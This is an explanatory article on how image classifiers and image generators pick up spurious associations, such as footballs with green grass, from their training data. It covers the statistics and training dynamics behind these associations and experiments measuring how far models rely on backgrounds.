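# How image models learn associations such as football with green grass, and how these appear in generated images

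## The football, the grass and the training pictures

Image models are computer programs that recognise what a picture shows or make new pictures. Almost all of them are neural networks. Engineers gather a large collection of pictures, usually from the web, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the collection. During training, the model also learns which things tend to appear together in the pictures.

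In most photographs of a football (the ball used in association football, or soccer), the ball is on or above grass. A model trained on these photographs can learn to recognise a football from the ball itself and from the large green area around it. It may come to rely on both, or mainly on the green. A model that generates images may draw grass whenever someone asks for a football, even if the request does not mention grass. Researchers have measured this kind of effect mostly with other pairs, such as cows and pasture, but the mechanism is the same.

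Co-occurrence means that two things appear in the same picture or caption, and also how often they do. A spurious correlation is a link that helps prediction in the training data but isn't part of what makes the object what it is, so it can fail elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works until the correlation breaks. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an introduction for young readers, describes a popular image-description website that correctly named a horse on grass and a camel in a desert. Given a picture of one horse and one camel together, the website returned "two camels" when the background was desert and "two horses" when it was greenery. These few pictures from one website illustrate a shortcut but don't show how common shortcuts are.

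### What the models learn to predict

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. ImageNet, a collection of pictures long used for this purpose, usually has 1,000 labels. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every label, and training lowers the average loss, a penalty for being wrong. The usual loss for one picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. It is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, the loss has no term for the background. If the network gives "football" the same probability, the loss is the same whether it relied on the ball or the grass.

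An image-text encoder learns from captions rather than a fixed set of labels. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for captions, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million picture-caption pairs. In training, the model receives a batch of pairs and has to predict which caption belongs to which picture. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure as pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing the others apart. Anything in the picture that helps to single out the right caption is useful for this. If only one caption in the batch is about football, a green pitch may be enough to identify it, even without the ball.

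A diffusion model makes pictures. Its training starts from a real photograph, to which the software adds random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything remains visible. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures and noise levels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

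Here ε is the noise the software added, *x*ₜ is the noisy picture at noise level *t*, *c* is the caption, and ε with the subscript θ is the network's prediction. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt in place of the caption. Predicting the noise well means predicting the picture underneath. When the caption is "football" and the noise hides nearly everything, guessing that the lower half is green lowers the loss on average, as long as most footballs in the collection lie on grass.

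### Where the link comes from

Part of the link between football and green exists before anyone takes a photograph, because it comes from the rules of the sport. The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes these rules, and the FA's *Law 1*, in the edition for 2026–27, covers the pitch. The surface must be natural or, where the competition's rules permit, artificial or a hybrid of the two, and "The colour of artificial surfaces must be green." The Law sets no colour for natural surfaces, so a pitch worn down to brown earth breaks no colour rule. According to UEFA, European football's governing body, IFAB approved artificial turf for international competition matches in February 2004. Artificial turf can be made in any colour, so it could easily have weakened the link between football and green if the rules didn't require it to be green. If IFAB changed the required colour to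 blue, photographs of matches on artificial turf would show blue pitches, but the balls would look the same.

Photographers add to this association because they are more likely to photograph a football match than a ball in a cupboard. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call this capture bias, the tendency of people to photograph a given object in similar ways. *OOWL500* (2021) notes that people photograph trees from all angles and distances, but web pictures of dogs tend to be close-ups of the face.

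Then people choose which pictures to publish, and others choose which published pictures go into the training collection. A newspaper's website publishes the goal and the celebration. A sports shop shows the ball on a white background, which creates a different association. A researcher who searches for "football" gets whatever websites have filed under that word. Torralba and Efros call the result selection bias. To test for it, they took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known collections, most of which were meant to be as varied as possible, and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even when they used only cars cropped from the pictures in five collections, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were overrepresented in one collection and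 racing cars in another.

That experiment is old and its collections were small by present standards, but the problem persists in larger ones. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that a classifier can still tell large collections apart with high accuracy, in good part by the objects in the pictures, and that one collection, YFCC, has a clearly greater variety of objects per picture than the others. The share of footballs shown on grass will therefore differ from one collection to another.

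Captions also matter, mostly because of what they leave out. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, distinguish "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying", and the grass under a football is seldom worth saying. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that speakers give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention how many people are standing behind the field.

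Kamath and colleagues also searched LAION, a web collection of billions of picture-caption pairs, for words about position, number, negation and time, and read samples by hand to see how often the words described the picture. They estimated the figure for position words such as "left of" at 0.1% of captions, whereas the single word "black" appears in 3.2%. These figures show that people leave things out on a large scale, but they don't cover backgrounds, so it is an inference that people leave out grass in the same way. Kamath and colleagues are less worried about colour. People rarely write "yellow banana", because readers will assume the banana is yellow, but models cope well because they can learn "yellow" from other objects.

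Wu and colleagues give an example closer to football. They show two photographs with the identical caption "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth", one with grass on the ground and the other with snow. In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) labelled the background in all 164,000 pictures in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Grass, sky, walls and other shapeless regions, which they call "stuff" as opposed to "things", cover 69.1% of the pixels but account for only 38.2% of the nouns in the captions. They take the second number as a sign of how much backgrounds matter to people, and it does show that captions don't leave out the background altogether. But COCO's captions were written by people asked to describe the picture. Someone who posts a holiday snapshot has no such task and probably mentions the ground less often.

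A classifier's labels leave out even more, because each picture usually has only one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, discuss an ImageNet picture of a person holding up a catch, which is labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet's labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so the label names only the fish.

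During training, the model associates the green pixels with words in the caption, so if the caption contains "football" but not "grass", it associates them with "football".

### Is the picture of a match, or of a ball?

Someone might ask a model whether a picture shows a football match or whether it contains a football. Grass is relevant to the first question because the pitch is part of the game, and Law 1 is entirely about the pitch. The FA's *Law 2* covers the ball, which must be spherical, made of suitable material, 68 to 70 cm around, 410 to 450 g at the start of the match, and at a pressure of 0.6 to 1.1 atmospheres. None of these requirements involves the surface the ball lies on, so a football in a bathtub is still a football.

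The same correlation can therefore be sound evidence for one question and spurious for the other. Bell and Wang argue that this is normal. They reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 treated "spurious" as a matter of cause and effect. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers) or because it is irrelevant to the task (104). They conclude that what counts as spurious depends on what the developer wanted the model to do. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) uses a different criterion. Oxen often stand on green pasture, and the paper calls the pasture a "correlated feature", reserving "spurious" for cases where it leads to a wrong prediction. By that standard, the link between football and grass becomes spurious when a model labels an empty lawn "football". If "spurious" means "no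 part of what makes the object what it is", the link is spurious from the start, even if the model's answers are all correct. This stricter definition is more useful for understanding models, because a model can have the weakness long before anyone sees it make the error.

Statisticians use the word in a plainer sense, for two variables that go together although neither causes the other. A causal graph shows this with arrows from causes to effects. Three variables can describe a photograph: the occasion when it was taken, whether it shows a football, and whether it shows grass. One arrow runs from the occasion to the football, because a match needs one, and another runs to the grass, because players meet on a pitch. No arrow joins the football and the grass, which go together because the occasion is a cause of both.

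Bell and Wang describe a popular test for such causal arrows, which is to change one variable and see whether the other changes too. Moving a ball to a car park doesn't make grass appear there, nor does laying turf in a back garden make a ball appear. But if the photographer goes to a chess tournament instead of a football match, the picture will contain neither a ball nor a pitch.

Their example of a common cause is the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the sky, even though lighting a lamp does not raise the sea. Statisticians would call that correlation spurious, but it is dependable because the moon's phase continues to affect both. Football is a less reliable common cause of balls and grass appearing together, because balls also turn up in shops, on beaches and under beds, where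 there is no match being played on grass.

The graph needs one more variable, whether the picture entered the collection, with arrows pointing to it from both the ball and the grass. If editors prefer pictures that show both, they publish a ball on a well-lit pitch but not one in a shed, and the link between ball and grass becomes stronger in the collection than in the world. Ye and colleagues trace many spurious correlations to this kind of selection.

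Surroundings can help identify an object, and people use them all the time. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) notes that context makes people faster and more accurate, but that deep learning systems often rely on it too heavily. In an example from Caesar and colleagues, a metal object in the sky is probably an aeroplane, and one in the water is probably a boat. With balls, the surroundings may provide most of the available information. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ping-pong, tennis and rugby balls are among the objects that often fill only a single token, one of the small patches into which the model divides a picture. The model then infers the label from the rest of the scene, much as a television viewer identifies the white speck in a wide shot of a stadium. The difference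 between people and models appears when an object doesn't match its surroundings, since people can still easily name a football in plain view on a bed.

### Ten thousand photographs

We can illustrate the strength of a link like this with an invented collection of 10,000 photographs. Of these, 500 contain a football, 2,000 contain grass, and 400 contain both.

| | Grass | No grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
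| Football | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No football | 1,600 | 7,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 football pictures, 400 show grass, so the probability of grass given a football is P(grass | football) = 0.8. In the whole collection, 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures show grass, so P(grass) = 0.2. Grass is therefore four times as likely in a football picture as in the collection overall.

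The 0.8 means little without the 0.2. If 8,000 of the 10,000 photographs had grass in them, 400 out of 500 would be exactly what chance predicts, and the football would reveal nothing about the ground. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) builds this comparison in. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

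Footballs appear in 5% of the photographs and grass in 20%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of the collection, or 100 photographs. They actually appear together in 400, which is 4 times as many, so the PMI is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A PMI of zero means that two things appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they appear together less often. For example, 400 photographs would be expected by chance to show a football without grass, but only 100 do, so the PMI of "football" and "no grass" is ln ¼ ≈ −1.39.

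PMI is the same in both directions, which can mislead. Grass also makes a football four times as likely, but only from 5% to 20%, since 1,600 of the 2,000 grass pictures have no ball. (This 20% matches the overall share of grass only by coincidence.) Caesar and colleagues noticed the same asymmetry in real pictures, where most cars are above a road but many roads have something else above them. A generator that reproduced the invented collection faithfully would put grass into 80% of its football pictures, but a football into only 20% of its grass pictures.

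Real counts exist for sports balls, though not for footballs alone. Madras and Zemel used the COCO-Stuff labels to identify each object's usual surroundings. They counted a background as usual if, on average across the pictures containing the object, it covered more of the picture than the object did, by a margin of more than 5% of the picture's area. By this measure, grass is usual for cows and road is usual for cars. Of the 860 test pictures with a sports ball, 151, or about 18%, had little or none of the usual surroundings. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% of footballs off the grass in the invented collection, because the COCO category includes the balls of every sport and its usual surroundings need not be grass.

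The measured association also depends on whether one counts objects in the pictures or words in the captions. Suppose that the word "football" appears in the captions of all 500 football pictures and no others. Suppose also that "grass" appears in 200 captions, only 10 of which belong to football pictures, because people rarely mention the grass when they describe a match. If the two words were independent, they would be expected to appear together in 0.05 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 10 captions, which is the actual number. The PMI of the words is therefore ln 1 = 0, while the PMI of the ball and the grass in the photographs is still 1.39. A researcher who searched only the captions would miss the association that a model trained on the photographs would be exposed to.

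## Why training makes use of the background

Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. A rule that helps with most pictures but fails badly on a few can therefore have the lowest average loss. Using the background is the best strategy as long as the model is later used on pictures like those it was trained on.

### A football in a sports hall

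Suppose a classifier has to tell footballs from basketballs. In its invented training collection the two are equally common, and 80% of the footballs but only 5% of the basketballs are on grass. Before the classifier looks at a picture, the odds of "football" are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by how much more often that evidence occurs with footballs than with basketballs:

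$$\frac{P(\text{football}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{basketball}\mid\text{picture})} = 1 \times \frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{football})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{basketball})} \times \frac{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{football})}{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{basketball})}$$

This form assumes that, for a given kind of ball, the visible shape doesn't depend on the ground. Grass multiplies the odds of "football" by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The absence of grass divides them by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75.

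A picture might show a football on the floor of a sports hall, half hidden behind a bench. The visible part of its shape favours "football" 4 to 1. The missing grass divides those odds by 4.75, leaving about 0.84 to 1, so the probability of "football" is 46% and the classifier answers "basketball". That answer is wrong for this picture, but it is the better guess because 54% of pictures with exactly this evidence show basketballs.

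To see the benefits and drawbacks of this policy, suppose that the shape in every picture favors one ball over the other by 4 to 1, and that it favors the correct ball in 80% of the pictures.

| Evidence used | Average loss | Accuracy on similar pictures | Accuracy when grass is equally common with both balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| Ground only | 0.36 | 87.5% | 50% |
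| Both | 0.28 | 87.5% | 50% |

Using both cues gives the lowest loss. But a 4-to-1 hint is never enough to outweigh the ground, so this classifier gets every football off the grass wrong. If the ball is in plain view, however, and its shape favours "football" 1,000 to 1, the odds of a football are still about 210 to 1 without the grass.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a more general version of this trade-off. They split each input into an object *x* and a background *y*, and let the correct label *g* depend only on the object, apart from some random noise. To measure how far a trained model *f* relies on the background, they swap in an unrelated object *x̃*, for instance a truck in front of the blue background of a boat, and check whether the output still follows the boat's label:

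$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, y),\, g\big)$$

If the model ignores the background, *C* is zero. Bombari and Mondelli's main results concern linear regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. Given enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on test data similar to the training data lies in a range where *C* is above zero and still rises as the penalty grows. Without any penalty, *C* is zero on average. This doesn't hold for networks with more parameters than training examples. When they trained a two-layer network of that kind, *C* stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. For a simpler, related model, they proved that the extra parameters themselves act as a penalty.

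### When the ball alone would be enough

Networks also use the background when the object is clearly visible and is enough to determine the label. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this, because a network that used only the object could bring the loss close to zero in those cases. The explanation has to come from the training procedure, which reaches some low-loss solutions more readily than others.

Training uses a procedure called gradient descent. For each of the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, the software calculates how a small change would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In 2020, four groups of researchers gave different accounts of why this leads networks to use the background.

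The first explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate two classes as well as that feature allows. If all footballs lie above some level of greenness and all basketballs below it, one straight cut is enough. If one class takes the middle values of a feature and the other takes both ends, the classifier needs two cuts.

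They then proved a theorem about a toy case with *d* inputs. One threshold on the first input is enough to separate the classes, the second input needs two, and the rest are noise. A network with one hidden layer of *k* units learns weights of about 2/√*k* on the first input. Its weights on the second barely move from their starting values, and are smaller by a factor that grows at least as fast as √*d*. The network therefore makes almost no use of the second input, even though it also separates the classes, because the first does so more simply.

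The theorem covers small networks on artificial data, so Shah and colleagues also tested standard image networks. They built pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph, a zero above a car or a one above a truck. The networks classified these pictures perfectly, and shuffling the photographs among the pictures did not change this, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In another experiment, on artificial data, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while several complex ones were fully reliable. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong, even though these were similar to the training data.

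Simplicity bias can explain a model's use of grass only if grass is simpler than a ball. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple. This is plausible for an even green pitch, but less so for a crowded stand behind a plain orange basketball. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work had no general definition of a feature and so had to use partly artificial pictures. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

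Later work measures simplicity in ways that suit backgrounds better. Bombari and Mondelli call a background simple if a few patterns account for most of its variation, as when large areas change colour together. When they evened out this variation in photographs of boats and trucks, the models relied less on the background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar effect with pictures of digits, 90% of which had the colour typical of their class. Colour accounted for most of the variation, and the networks learned it first. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few coarse patterns in pictures of textures, even though the many fine ones predicted the label better. A pitch is large, even and coarse, so all three results suggest that networks would learn it early.

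However, this bias can be changed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, identifies the strongest directions in its weights, and then trains again with those directions blocked. With this method, networks learned complex features on a difficult test problem. The paper doesn't establish whether the method scales to larger networks.

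### Why the ball doesn't catch up

A network that learns the grass first could still learn the ball later. Gradient starvation is an account of why it often doesn't. With two classes, the loss for one picture is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The picture's influence on the next step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 at the start, when *m* = 0, and about 0.007 when *m* = 5. Once the grass alone has brought a football picture to a margin of 5, the picture has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on the weights, including those that could have come to detect the ball.

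Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with *s*₁ the larger, and let *z*₂* be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

If the grass becomes a stronger feature, the network responds less to the ball, even though the ball is as informative as before. The proof assumes two classes, two features that overlap in the examples, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues shifted two groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then used only the horizontal direction to tell them apart. Training longer, changing the optimiser or adding the usual penalties didn't help. The researchers add that starvation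 can be useful, because it may keep a network from fitting weak features that are only noise.

The assumption of near-linearity was a serious limit, because such a network hardly develops new features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) dropped this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their model, the label depends on whether two particular inputs are equal or different, which neither input reveals alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, the exceptions. They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses the real signal. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after as much training as the network would need to learn the real signal without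 the shortcut.

"Rare enough" means that λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a constant share of exceptions, the result can be quite different. The shortcut stops growing once the loss on the exceptions outweighs what it still gains on the other examples, and the signal gets a chance. In simulations with a large enough share, several of the network's ten neurons picked up the signal after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network hadn't forgotten it. For a simplified version with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how fast the signal grows:

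$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

That gives a rate of about 0.44 with 20% exceptions, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%. If one football in five is off the grass, the network's learning of the ball can catch up with its learning of the grass fairly soon, but if it is one in a thousand, training may well end first. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case. Their theory also depends on how training is run. Their theorem assumes small steps, whereas *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps make networks less dependent on such correlations.

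### Tasks in which the ball is easy to learn

Simplicity and starvation both suggest that the background wins because it is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked what happens when the object is easy too. They considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The object alone determines the label.
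- Objects look the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the background has nothing to do with the object's exact appearance.
- The background has only two values in training, such as green and brown.
- The input lists object and background separately, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

The smallest such task has four points, which we can read as a football on grass, a football off grass, a basketball on grass and a basketball off grass. Many lines separate the footballs from the basketballs, and the max-margin classifier is the one farthest from the nearest points. Here it ignores the background completely, however rare footballs off grass and basketballs on grass are, because it depends only on the positions of the points and not on how many pictures lie on each.

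Real footballs don't all lie on one point, and this leads to what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. In collections of digits and small photographs, they found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more pictures by the same margin. They suspect that larger collections contain more difficult examples. Let ‖*w*_all‖ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the pictures by the object alone, and ‖*w*_min‖ the size needed for the exceptions alone. The exceptions are few, so ‖*w*_min‖ is much smaller. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small if it uses the background for the ordinary pictures and the object only for the exceptions. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that achieve a given margin, so this is what it does. With *r* = ‖*w*_min‖/‖*w*_all‖ and a background value of +1 or −1, its weight on the background satisfies

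$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If *r* is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to reverse the label of a picture with a margin of 1. If *r* is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11. The theorem applies to linear classifiers, and it relies on the observation that the weights grow without explaining why they do.

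A statistical skew comes from the numbers of pictures, and it can mislead gradient descent even on the four points. Suppose the background agrees with the label in a share *p* of the pictures and has the value +*B* or −*B*. At the start all pictures have about the same influence, so the first steps push the background weight in proportion to (2*p* − 1)*B*. That is zero for *p* = 0.5 and 0.6*B* for *p* = 0.8. Later steps correct the mistake, but very slowly. After training time *t*, the background's contribution relative to the object's is at most of the order of

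$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

A lower bound on the model's reliance on the background also shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, so halving it requires squaring the training time *t*, for instance from a thousand units to a million. Nobody trains for that long, so some reliance remains.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of every picture, one with the usual background cue and one with the opposite cue. They then duplicated the pictures with the usual cue until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained nothing new, so the geometry was unchanged, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the cue. Near-identical pictures of the same football match could have a similar effect in a web collection.

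### Learning the exceptions by heart

A network can also learn to label a picture of a football in a sports hall by memorising that one picture, perhaps from a scratch on the floor. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this can make larger networks worse at recognising rare combinations. They weighted the training pictures so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones, and measured each network's error on the combination on which it did worst. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst combination. Networks large enough to fit every training picture had errors above 60% on theirs, although their average error was lower. A test with water birds and land birds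 showed the same trend.

Their explanation is that a network able to memorise still tends to memorise as little as possible. If the invented collection has 1,000 pictures of footballs and 1,000 of basketballs, classifying by the ground gets 250 of the 2,000 wrong (200 footballs off the grass and 50 basketballs on it). Classifying by the half-visible shape gets 400 wrong. A network that uses the ground therefore has fewer exceptions to memorise.

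In the toy model of Sagawa and colleagues, each example has an object value, a background value and *N* noise values unique to it. A linear classifier memorises an example by putting weight on its noise. If the classifier uses the background, the squared size of its weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of exceptions, meaning examples whose background doesn't match their object. If it uses the object, the squared size grows at least in proportion to the total number of examples. Gradient descent tends towards the smaller weights. Their theorem shows that the worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise values, but can stay below a quarter with none. The theorem assumes that the object is a noisier guide than the background and that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, which is extreme.

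Network size seems to matter less when nobody reweights the pictures. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that, under ordinary training, larger networks generally do no worse on the rarest combinations and sometimes do better, especially if they were first trained on other pictures. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that ordinary training worked poorly for rare groups at every size, and that larger networks did worse in that they lost the benefit of reweighting.

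Memorisation may matter more than size. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear model that distinguishes cows from camels, with grass and sand as backgrounds. If the examples have no individual details, the model first relies on the background, then learns to use the animal because the background gives the wrong label for exceptions such as cows on sand. If the examples do have such details, the model uses them to memorise the exceptions. The training loss falls to zero, leaving no error that would make the model learn to use the animal, so it labels new pictures by their background.

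A model can learn to rely on the background even if it has fewer parameters than training pictures. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input determined the label perfectly. Another agreed with the label in only 90% of the examples but was ten times as large, which made it faster to learn. The model classified all the training examples correctly, yet it scored below 40% on a test in which the second input usually indicated the wrong label. Their theorem requires the number of inputs to be large relative to the number of exceptions, the examples where the second input disagrees with the label. The model therefore needs enough capacity to memorise the exceptions, but not the whole training set. They attribute the reliance on the second input to training's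 tendency towards the max-margin solution. They propose loss functions that discourage very large margins, and these reduced the reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

There is also some evidence from deep networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of rare combinations to certain critical neurons. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the rare combinations but hardly changed accuracy on the common ones.

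### What more pictures can change

If the invented collection grows from 2,000 to 20,000 pictures in the same proportions, grass still multiplies the odds of "football" by 16 and its absence divides them by 4.75. The classifier still labels the half-hidden football in the sports hall "basketball". For balls that are hard to see, more pictures of the same kind only make the classifier's estimates of these ratios more precise.

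For balls in plain view, more data can help, provided that it includes exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule *p* costs *L*(*p*) bits to write down, plus some bits for every label that it fails to predict with certainty. For *N* pictures, the total cost is

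$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(\text{label}\mid\text{picture})\big]$$

A simple rule takes few bits to write down, which matters most when the number of pictures, *N*, is small. A more accurate rule takes more bits to write down but saves bits on every picture, so it gives a shorter total description once *N* is large enough for the savings to exceed the extra bits.

Suppose a rule based on the ball takes 5,000 more bits to describe than one based on the grass, and the ball rule is never wrong. If the grass rule is wrong for 10% of the pictures, encoding the labels with it takes about 0.47 extra bits per picture, so a learner that minimizes total bits switches to the ball rule at about 10,700 pictures. With 1% exceptions it switches at about 62,000, and with 0.1% at about 438,000. Without exceptions it never switches, because the grass rule predicts every label and takes fewer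 bits to describe.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on differently sized collections of coloured digits. The predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. But the real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory compares rules that each use a single kind of feature.

Their experiments also showed that more data can make networks rely on a background cue again. Every picture carried a small watermark. The watermarks could predict the label better than the digit did, but only for a network that had learned many different ones. Networks trained on a moderate number of pictures relied on the digit, while those trained on more pictures learned the watermarks and relied less on the digit. A similar cue in football pictures might be the floor markings of particular sports halls, which a network could learn only from a very large collection.

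Adding pictures that break the correlation removes the advantage of using the background. The original 2,000 pictures show 800 footballs on grass and 200 off it, and 50 basketballs on grass and 950 off it. With 750 more footballs off grass and 750 more basketballs on it, each ball appears in 800 pictures on grass and 950 off it. Grass now multiplies the odds by 1, so it carries no information about which ball is in the picture. The football behind the bench keeps its 4-to-1 odds, so the best classifier labels it a football.

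When such pictures are hard to find, developers can discard common ones instead. Keeping 50 pictures of each combination would leave only 200 of the original 2,000. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the celebrity photographs this way, keeping 3.4% of them. A large network trained on those had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs with reweighting. However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can disadvantage a group even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if that group's pictures are more complex for the network. Footballs in cluttered, badly lit halls could be such a group.

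## How far image classifiers rely on the background

In an early demonstration, reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the five most confident tags included "cow", "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, they included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the water, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

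To measure how often such errors happen, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Each camera has a constant background, and no photographer picks the scene. They trained a classifier to tell 15 kinds of animal apart in pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same places and 41% of pictures from nine other places, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, but it also enlarges the animal, so the background may not account for the whole improvement. Even with the crops, the error rate more than doubled at the new places, so other differences between the cameras, such as the lighting, probably mattered too.

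### Objects on other backgrounds

A more controlled test changes only the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 for this purpose. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect, vehicle and musical instrument, with 450 test pictures each. Software cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. For some tests, the researchers removed the object and covered the gap with strips of the surrounding scene. They avoided using neural networks to fill the gap because a network might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

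Networks trained only on pictures without objects still classified 40 to 50% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, but this result doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier uses that information.

Xiao and colleagues measured how far classifiers rely on the background by cutting objects out of pictures and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might stand where a different dog had stood. Others came from a class chosen at random. Both kinds of picture have the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the background. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the study's nine classes was right on 96.3% of normal pictures, 89.9% of objects on same-class backgrounds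 and 75.6% of objects on random backgrounds. Replacing same-class backgrounds with random ones therefore lowered its accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. For networks trained on all of ImageNet, the drop was 6 to 14 points.

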